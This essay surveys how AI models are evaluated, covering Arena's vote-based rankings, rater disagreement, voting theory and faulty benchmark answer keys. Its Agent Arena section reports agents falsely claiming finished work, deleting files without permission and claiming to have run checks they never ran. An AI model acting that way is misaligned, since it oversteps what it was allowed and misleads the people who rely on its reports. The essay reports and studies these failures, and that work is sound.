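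In a hypothetical case, model A gets 64 percent of the votes against model B, which gives it a lead of 100 rating points, but 60 of those points come from A's answers usually being longer. If the answers had the same length and formatting, A would lead by 40 points and get about 56 percent of the votes.

Arena reports that when LMSYS corrected for presentation, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. These models are old now, but the size of the shift suggests that presentation accounted for a good part of some models' rank.

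Style is often part of quality, and the corrected rating is a better measure of quality only when it isn't. A patient who has to book a repeat test is better off with that instruction in bold on the first line, but style control removes any votes the answer gained from the bold type. Length is also hard to separate from content. An answer that also explains the kidney results will be longer, and if people vote for it because of the explanation, the calculation may credit some of those votes to length. The four features also leave out other ways to please a reader, such as flattery.

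Arena now accepts part of this objection. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," it wrote in July 2026. It said the deeper worry is that a stylish answer can hide errors, and its new remedy is to look for those errors.

### Checking claims and following agents

To produce Arena's factuality ranking, software first picks out the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins on factuality, and a wide gap counts as a bigger win. Arena fits the ranking to both these results and the users' votes, giving factuality a weight of 25 percent. Readers have to switch this ranking on, since the standard one still uses preference alone.

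Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way and found that 87 percent of those in ordinary text conversations were true. Answers averaged five claims each, and if errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Arena says its checker is very pedantic, so some of the errors are probably trivial.

The more important finding is that models' scores for preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated. Most of the models that people liked best lost points as factuality was given more weight. But the combined score is still relative, because a model can win a factuality contest with claims that are 60 percent likely to be true if its rival's are only 50 percent likely to be.

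For agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, Arena gave up paired votes altogether. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, assigns a model to each session at random and records how the work goes. Random assignment matters because otherwise a model might look bad only because people gave it harder jobs. At launch, the ranking averaged five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Where the evidence comes from |
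|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as a success | User |
| Praise and complaint | The user's praise outnumbers complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's response to a correction | User |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few further commands after one fails | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

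By August 13, Arena (2026) had ranked 49 models from about 1.8 million sessions. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, with a "net improvement" of 12.19 percent over a baseline mix of models. Arena revised the signals in November.

Three of the five original signals still depended on what the user thought. Arena also noticed that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well mark the task as a success.

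The Alignment Index, from October, compares how often 27 models fail in this way across 90,000 agent sessions. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it checks whether agents do things nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena reports that newer generations of models do better, but that even leading models have deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

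Arena still collects votes on a large scale. In June 2026, its chief executive reported a total of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). In February, Arena had cited "5+ million" votes behind one of its products, so the two counts probably cover different things.

### Who pays for the ranking

In September 2025, Arena began selling evaluations to businesses and to the AI labs whose models it ranks. By June 2026, its sales were running at $100 million a year. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports.

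Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but it earns money from companies that want to rank well. It also has its own product in the rankings, Max, which routes requests to different models. Four days after announcing the new funding, Arena advertised Max on the strength of its performance in Agent Arena. None of this shows that anyone has tampered with a ranking. Arena has published its ranking software (LMArena, *Arena-Rank*), so outsiders can check how it calculates the rankings, but the software is less help in checking decisions such as which votes to discard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticises the private tests that companies run on the site before release. LMArena has defended these tests as a way to fit models to people's preferences.

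### What the new measures imply about votes

Arena's factuality score takes points off for false answers even when users are happy with them. If human satisfaction were the ultimate measure, the score would have nothing to correct. Arena therefore treats a vote as evidence of quality that can be mistaken. Chiang and colleagues had already treated votes this way in 2024, when they attributed most of the gap between voters and fact-checking students to voters who made mistakes or overlooked errors.

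Arena could reply that people would vote differently if they knew which claims were false, so the correction only brings the ranking closer to what they really want. This defence is reasonable and keeps the user as the judge. But Arena would then be conceding that the votes it collects aren't the ones that matter most, at least when visitors can't spot an error by reading. A visitor's vote is still about the best evidence available on something like the tone of a letter.

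The reply also leaves open how much factuality should count. Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy, but the company itself chose the 25 percent, the five signals for agents and the rule for averaging them. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, the rule for combining the parts of a concept belongs to its definition. In Arena's own results, OpenAI's models rise or hold steady as factuality gains weight, while Anthropic's fall or hold steady. Two evaluators with the same votes and fact checks could therefore choose different weights and name different winners.

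## Who decides what counts as a good answer

Arena's visitors vote on answers, but the company decided how much a false claim should count against a popular answer. Somebody makes a decision like this in every evaluation of open-ended answers. There are good arguments for leaving it to the developer, subject experts, paid raters, the users, the groups an answer affects, or a representative sample of the public.

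Developers write policies, which some call constitutions or model specs, for how their models should behave. A policy applies one standard to every answer, and outsiders can object to particular lines if the company publishes it. But someone has to choose the principles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that the researchers who introduced the idea of training a model on a constitution called their own choice of principles "fairly ad-hoc". Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that people still have to use discretion when two principles conflict.

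Experts can catch mistakes that other people miss, such as a wrong explanation of a blood test. But a doctor may not know how a frightened patient wants to hear the news. Users know that best, and they also know what they meant to ask. Paid raters have neither advantage, but they can all work from the same guidelines, and an evaluator can afford to hire enough of them to see how widely opinions vary.

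Sometimes an answer hurts someone outside these groups. Someone who asks for a joke about wheelchair users may love the result, but the wheelchair users who hear it later had no say in judging it. This is the best reason for asking affected groups. The wider public should be consulted too, because chatbots affect people who never use them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a panel the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives. They expect wider input to make systems fairer, catch more mistakes and make people more willing to accept the outcome.

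### How often people disagree

The choice of judge would hardly matter if all these people gave the same verdicts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large study of whether they do. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

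The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the raters talked about. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the order of the top ten changed even between random samples of 100 people. Kirk and colleagues also calculated how often Americans would choose each model's answer from a set of four. They would choose the most popular model's answer only 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

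PRISM has one rater per conversation, so differences in taste are mixed up with differences in topic. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *DICES Dataset* by having 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They discarded the work of 19 raters who had rushed or given every conversation the same label. A safety expert at Google also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34 percent of conversations. In most of these, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts belonged to the team that writes the guidelines for raters, so they may have been stricter partly because they knew the rules better.

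*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had written some of the answers to reflect opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. The average participant was near the middle, but in every country many people leaned clearly one way or the other. Nearly all of the 21 models tested in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. Answers written to be opposites probably divide people more than ordinary answers do. Still, the finding points to a problem with votes, because people can only choose from what they are shown. When a model produced four answers in the usual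 way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

Disagreement about single answers doesn't always change a leaderboard. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs of judges were unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. The two groups still ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying much on this result, because with only six models, neighbours in the ranking are far apart. Jha estimates that switching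 from one group of raters to the other would change at least one model's rank 86 percent of the time on a leaderboard of ten models, and almost always on one of twenty. The estimate assumes that the switch affects each model independently, which is hard to check with only six.

### Error, unclear instructions and values

Two raters can disagree because one made a mistake, because the instructions were unclear, or because they have different values. A majority vote treats all three causes the same way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) argues that each needs its own remedy. Mistakes call for better rater training, unclear instructions need rewriting, and differences in values require a decision about whose views to include.

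Oesterling and colleagues looked for these causes in the DICES ratings by finding simple rules that reproduced each rater's labels and comparing them with rules that reproduced the experts' labels. Some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough, so it is hard to call these raters wrong.

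Disagreements between groups of raters are the most likely to reflect differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with college degrees labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. A statistical method picked out these individual conversations, and Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education caused the differences.

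The causes of disagreement are often hard to tell apart. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from noise. One test is to show raters the instructions again, then clarify them, asking for a new verdict each time. Raters who misread the task should change their answers after rereading the instructions, and those who were unsure what the rule meant should change theirs after the clarification. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about values. But a clarification can hide a choice of values. If the company adds a line saying that changing the subject is safe, all the raters may follow it, including those who think the policy is bad.

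Many disagreements are less serious than this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) categorized examples in which raters preferred different answers, and found that they often disagreed about length, layout and personal taste, and about when and how a model should refuse. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with human raters mostly on texts that the humans also disagree about. It attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, although a difference in values could produce the same pattern.

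### Concepts that a definition can't settle

If people disagree only because a word such as "harmless" lacks a definition, defining it can settle the disagreement. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that for some concepts, a definition will never end the argument. He imagined a bowling competition with no points, referees or final. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin. Each team's supporters call their own team "the champions". They all mean the team that plays best, but they disagree about what playing best involves.

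Gallie's definition of an essentially contested concept has five conditions. The concept must express approval of some achievement, and the achievement must have several parts. People must be able to rank the importance of those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as the achievement must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. Finally, each side must know that others dispute its use of the word and must defend its use against theirs.

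These conditions don't distinguish a contested concept from confusion between different uses of one word, so Gallie added two more. All sides must trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept, as rival democratic movements do with the French Revolution. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or improves what the example achieved.

Fairness fits Gallie's account well. One of his own cases is social justice, which some people understand as rewarding merit and others as giving everyone who cooperates a decent life. An evaluator who asks a chatbot to divide a scholarship fund between the best students and the poorest ones can define "fair" as precisely as they like, but they will only be choosing one side of that disagreement.

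Harmlessness fits less well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators use "safety" to cover very different problems. Someone worried about recipes for poison and someone worried about insults are thinking of different examples, and separate tests would settle much of their disagreement. Some of these problems would still be contested. Whether a sentence is hate speech can depend on who says it to whom, and people weigh protection from abuse against freedom of expression differently.

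Most disputes about helpfulness fail Gallie's fifth condition. A person who wants a short answer doesn't usually think that someone who wants a long one has misunderstood what help is, and knowing who is asking settles the dispute. It doesn't settle the dispute when a student asks for a finished essay, because some people think that helping means doing what the student asks and others think it means teaching them to write.

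*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies a similar check to "intelligence" and finds that the concept has several of Gallie's features, but leaves open whether the rival camps share an example.

Gallie thought that arguing about contested concepts could be useful, even if there is no general principle for choosing the best use. A good argument can give a wavering supporter a reason to change sides, and even opponents may see its force. He also thought that people who recognise a concept as contested should value rival uses as a source of criticism of their own. An evaluator can act on this by publishing results under more than one definition. In the invented example of demeaning text, the evaluator would publish both the totals that favour System B and those that favour System A.

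### What a majority can hide

Suppose 100 raters compare answers X and Y to a request for a joke. Sixty slightly prefer X, and forty find X seriously offensive. X wins the vote 60 to 40, which Arena's formula would turn into a lead of about 70 points. The lead would be the same if the forty had found X a little less funny than Y.

Asking how strongly people feel can reverse the result. If the raters score X against Y from −10 to 10, and the sixty give it 1 while the forty give it −8, the average is

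$$\frac{60 \times 1 + 40 \times (-8)}{100} = -2.6$$

Y now wins, but the average would also be −2.6 if most people disliked X a little and nobody was offended, so it doesn't show the split either. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly to capture strength of feeling, and they accept that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings.

It matters whether the forty are the same people each time. If they share a religion that X mocks, they will lose the vote on every joke of this kind, and a model chosen by such votes will keep offending them. PRISM contains a milder version of this problem. Americans as a whole seemed to do better on average when 100 randomly selected white Americans chose the model than when a representative 100 Americans did, but non-white Americans did worse.

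Developers can build the same problem into a model during training. They commonly ask people to vote between pairs of answers, then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people like. Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual method, in an idealized case, ranks answers by the share of votes each would get against a randomly chosen alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. It tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This gives the minority some protection when there are many answers to choose from, though critics say it rewards blandness. Many developers remove that protection by first reducing the votes on each pair to the majority's choice, so that a win by 60 to 40 counts the same as a win by 99 to 1.

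### When the majority goes in a circle

Comparing three or more answers creates a further difficulty. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One answer offers religious comfort, one asks about the person who died, and one gives practical advice about the coming weeks. Three groups of raters rank the answers as follows.

| Group (invented) | Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
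|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | Religious comfort | Asking about the person | Practical advice |
| B | 40 | Asking about the person | Practical advice | Religious comfort |
| C | 25 | Practical advice | Religious comfort | Asking about the person |

Religious comfort beats asking about the person by 60 to 40, because groups A and C prefer it. Asking about the person beats practical advice by 75 to 25, and practical advice beats religious comfort by 65 to 35. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer we pick, most raters would prefer another.

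The winner therefore depends on the voting rule. If we drop practical advice, which has the fewest first choices, group C's votes pass to religious comfort, and it wins by 60 to 40. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, asking about the person wins with 115 points, against 95 for religious comfort and 90 for practical advice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce three different winners.

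Adding an option can also change the result. If the only options are religious comfort and asking about the person, religious comfort wins by 60 to 40. When practical advice is added, the Borda count puts asking about the person first, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original two. Arena's rating formula would do the same if these were three models and each pair got the same number of votes. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where adding several near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others.

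The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, the only voting rule that meets three requirements is to copy one person's ranking and ignore everybody else's. First, the rule must turn people's rankings into one consistent group ranking, whatever those rankings are. Second, if everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking must do the same. Third, the group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

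The theorem rules out a perfectly neutral way to turn any set of rankings into a single ranking for everyone. It doesn't show that voting is useless or that all rules are equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to drop the last demand and let the comparison between two options depend on the other options. Majority voting works when there are only two options, and it often works with more if people's rankings are similar enough. Because the theorem is about rankings, it doesn't directly cover rules that use strength of feeling, though these rules have to compare one person's feelings with another's. The circle above is an invented example, so it doesn't show how often real raters produce one.

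### More than one standard

Arrow's problem arises because everyone has to accept the same ranking. An election has to produce one government, but a chatbot can give different answers to different people, and an evaluator can publish more than one score.

The simplest proposal is to report results by group. In the example of the joke, this would show that the sixty mildly liked X and the forty were offended. It works less well when people within a group disagree. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests for harm and recorded their backgrounds, moral values and personalities. These traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when combinations of traits were included, while features of the requests explained 27 percent. The paper argues that the small share still reflects a systematic pattern, and it deliberately included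 many borderline requests, where disagreement is highest. But a table of results by age and sex would leave most of the disagreement among these raters unexplained.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three other ways for a model to handle disagreement. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, which the paper calls Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. It can adapt to a particular perspective, which is steerable pluralism. Or its answers can vary in the same proportions as the views of some population, which is distributional pluralism. An evaluator would test Overton pluralism by looking for missing views, steerable pluralism by checking whether the model takes on the requested perspective faithfully, and distributional pluralism by comparing many answers with a survey.

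A list of the range of views is useful to someone writing about abortion law, and Conitzer and colleagues mention voting rules that can pick a small set of answers for it. Such a list is a poor reply to someone in mourning, who would be better served by a model that adapts to them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, and Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings more accurately when fitted to individual raters. But adapting to the user does nothing for other people, such as wheelchair users when a model has learned that the user enjoys jokes about them. Kirk and colleagues add that people can prefer things that are bad for themselves.

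When an evaluation needs a single verdict, the evaluator can choose a jury and state who is on it. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a version of this called jury learning, in which software models individual raters and the developer specifies whose judgements should count. If a jury of 12 reflects the raters in the joke example, about seven members will prefer X and five will object, so X will pass. If the evaluator gives seven seats to people from the offended group because the joke is about them, X will fail. Neither jury is neutral, but readers can see who is on it and argue for a different one. At present they often can't, because developers disclose so little about their raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found that, after 2022, the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their raters were or how those raters had been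 trained.

Oesterling and colleagues instead suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's safety rules, so that an answer counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects minorities from being outvoted on harm. But the added rules can only make the standard stricter, so the method doesn't help a minority that thinks the majority blocks too much.

### Whether pluralism permits anything

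Even when several standards are acceptable, an answer can be wrong, because many questions have checkable answers. A chatbot that calls an HbA1c of 49 normal is wrong however many raters like the reply. Votes can be useful evidence about facts, and Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that input from diverse people improves accuracy, but votes don't change the result of a blood test. But no measurement will settle whether a mourner should hear about God, and the mourner is the best judge of that.

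Many requests involve both facts and values. The shape of the Earth is a fact, so a chatbot that agreed with the flat-earther would fail under any reasonable standard. Whether it should correct the person or politely change the subject to Mount Everest depends partly on how one weighs honesty against courtesy. It also depends on whether people hold a false belief more firmly after a chatbot lets it pass, which researchers could measure. If they do, some raters who accepted the change of subject might reconsider. Others might still prefer courtesy after learning this, and only their disagreement with the raters who favor correction would clearly be about values.

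An evaluator can therefore check the factual claims first, give the raters the results, and ask them to judge only the rest. For the blood-test letter, doctors would check the figures and the advice to repeat the test, and patients would judge the tone. Opening with the instruction to book a test may lead more people to book but may also alarm them, so someone would still have to decide whether to put it first. A trial can measure both effects, but people have to decide how much alarm is acceptable in exchange for more bookings.

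Some people will also dispute where facts end and values begin, and which answers are "reasonable" enough to belong in the range that Sorensen and colleagues describe. Whoever draws those lines has real power. But anyone who wants a claim to stop being treated as fact has to produce evidence against it, which flat-earthers don't have.

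## Are the faults in the tests or in the concepts?

A benchmark can mislead because its answer key has errors, which researchers can correct, or because nobody knows what "reasoning" means for a machine, which even a perfect key wouldn't fix. Over the past two years, researchers have found far more wrong answers in well-known tests than the people who built them expected. Correcting those answers changes scores a great deal, but it doesn't settle whether the tests measure the abilities they are named after.

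### What 29 reviewers found

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues describes in detail how researchers build them. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a small language model cut those to 522. (In a trial on 50 papers, the model found eight of the nine that a human would have kept.) Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure and how.

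| Finding | Share | Agreement between reviewers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% of benchmarks | 0.073 |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 0.317 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of benchmarks | 0.146 |
| Argues for its own validity | 53.4% of benchmarks | 0.305 |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% of benchmarks | Not reported |

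The last column comes from 46 papers that two experts reviewed separately. Some of their agreement would have happened by chance, so Bean and colleagues corrected for it with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P$ is the share of papers on which the two experts agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Across 30 questions the average was 0.524, which is moderate, but the questions behind the best-known figures did worse. On whether a paper defines its concept, a yes-or-no question, the experts agreed 53.7 percent of the time. That gives $(0.537 - 0.5)/0.5$, or about 0.07, hardly better than tossing coins.

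The 78.2 percent figure is therefore uncertain. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. Both figures could be correct if many of the definitions were vague. When two experts can't agree on whether a paper defines its concept, the definition probably isn't very clear.

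The figures are also getting old. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) compares benchmarks from the first eight months of 2024 with those from the same months of 2026. The share that test agents rose by at least 15 percentage points, and the share that use model graders rose by at least 10, even if up to 5 percent of each year's papers didn't belong in the sample. Newer tests may therefore have a different mix of faults.

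### GSM8K against eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, of which two concern the concept, four the tasks, and two the results. They try out the recommendations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Part of the test | Recommendation | What GSM8K does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Define it | Presents school problems as a probe of "informal reasoning" | Separate measures of reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
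| Concept | Argue that the test is valid | Explains how it improves on older problem sets | An account of how these problems relate to logical reasoning in general |
| Tasks | Measure nothing else | Its creators gave their own model a calculator | A calculator, or something like it, for every model |
| Tasks | Make them representative | Its writers started from varied prompts, and people checked the problems | Reworded versions of the problems |
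| Tasks | Admit the limits of reused data | All the problems are new | Nothing |
| Tasks | Prepare for contamination | Nothing | Hidden questions, and a marker text that helps developers filter the test out of training data |
| Results | Use statistics | Has many problems and reports several runs with their spread | Nothing |
| Results | Analyse the errors | Nothing | A list of the kinds of mistake models make |

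The lack of protection against contamination has done some damage. Models score noticeably lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause. This seems right, because a model that had only practised on thousands of similar problems, as in the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, should do well on the new questions too.

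Even so, they judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. They doubt only the inference from that performance to logical reasoning. Somebody could fill most of the gaps in the right-hand column in a few weeks, but explaining how school problems relate to logical reasoning requires a theory of reasoning that nobody has.

### Convenient questions and leaked answers

About 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, using whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. The remedy is to describe the full range of problems and then sample from it at random, perhaps with a quota for each type.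 Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling.

Contamination is harder to prevent. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming ability, asks a model to fix 500 real faults in open-source software. A fix counts if it passes a set of automatic tests that the model can't see. But the faults and their official fixes are public, so a model may have read them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's model recited a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

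Memory helps most when a task is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its reasoning and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A better programmer who had never seen the software's release notes would have failed that task.

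New tests with secret questions do seem to leak less, but outsiders can't check those questions for mistakes.

### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath shows how many mistakes can survive in a mostly secret test, even one that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, which runs the test, first estimated that 7 percent of its problems were faulty (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). That June, Epoch AI released a new version with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 42 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

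Other tests have fewer faults. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that an audit of 14 Arabic benchmarks removed at most 3.1 percent of the questions in any of them, although it also reports that the makers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, revised 28 of its 89 tasks. Auditors can also disagree about the same test. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, estimated that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, did its own check and put the figure at 18 percent, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025).

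Very hard tests may collect errors because of how people build them. Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that an AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This filter removes many sound questions but keeps nearly all those with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80 percent of the sound ones. If all 50 bad questions pass the filter, they remain alongside 190 sound ones, and the share of wrong keys rises from 5 percent to 21 percent.

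Errors also spread from one test to another. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6 percent of benchmarks reused material from older ones, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces wrong labels that passed unchanged from old datasets into new tests. These labels can help detect memorisation, because a model that repeatedly gives the wrong answers marked as correct has probably memorised them. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers.

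The physics benchmarks show how much a bad answer key can distort a score. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They blamed a flawed question or reference answer for 194 and the grading for 95, which left 19 real mistakes by the model. One of the grading errors was on a problem that asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight $P$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the grading software gave no credit.

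After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. The score rose because the physicists dropped 86 of the 202 questions. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 of 202 to about 91 of 116. Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that this model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They would have missed any flawed question on which the model happened to match the key, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

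Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, is more convincing. They checked every question regardless of the model's answer, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the model's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

Hardt's defence of benchmarks would still hold if bad keys lowered every model's score by about the same amount, and sometimes they do. In *From Small to Large* (2026), one language model audited the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key that it challenged. Removing the 125 questions that still looked faulty raised the scores of 12 models by two or three points and changed the order only of two that had been tied. On PHYBench, another of the physics tests, corrections changed the ranking much more. GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three leading models, with 26.5 percent, to first, with 90.2 percent.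 Most of PHYBench's faults were in software that rejected correct formulas written in an unexpected form, which probably hurts some models more than others. Even a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of systems that are within a point of each other, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out.

These faults can be repaired, but the repairs don't always work. Three software engineers had vetted each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. When OpenAI later had engineers re-examine 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended that everybody switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the newer test's tasks are broken and withdraws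 the recommendation.

By then, the best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, so errors in a benchmark can raise a score as well as lower it.

### What a two-point lead is worth

Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks in the review used any statistical test, so readers usually have to judge for themselves whether a small difference is meaningful. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 390. A leaderboard would show scores of 80 and 78 percent, and A's developer would probably announce a record.

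The models will have solved mostly the same tasks, and those tell us nothing about which is better. Say that A solved 35 tasks that B missed and B solved 25 that A missed. If the two models were equally good, each of these 60 tasks would be like a coin toss, and 60 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time. The standard error of the lead, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample of tasks to another, is

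$$\frac{\sqrt{35 + 25 - (35-25)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95 percent range for A's lead therefore runs from about −1 to 5 points, and B could easily be the better model. If the models went on disagreeing at this rate, the test would need about 1,150 tasks before a two-point lead fell outside the usual range of chance.

The same lead would be solid evidence if the models differed on only ten tasks and A solved all ten, because chance would produce a split that lopsided only once in 512 tries. Readers need to know how many tasks the models differed on, which the two percentages don't show.

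Error bars reflect only random variation. A wrong answer key marks the same correct answer wrong on every run, so even a correctly calculated margin of error for the old version of FrontierMath would not have reflected the errors in its key.

### Giving a model a test made for people

Even if all of these faults were fixed, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) would still object to much of what people conclude from the scores. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, they call it an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring, to give a model a human test and read the result as the same human trait. Similarly, a reading of zero from a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm would not mean that the robot had died.

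Psychologists don't simply write down questions and add up the answers. They try the questions on a sample of the people the test is for, check statistically which answers vary together, and drop the questions that don't work. A simple model of one question is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

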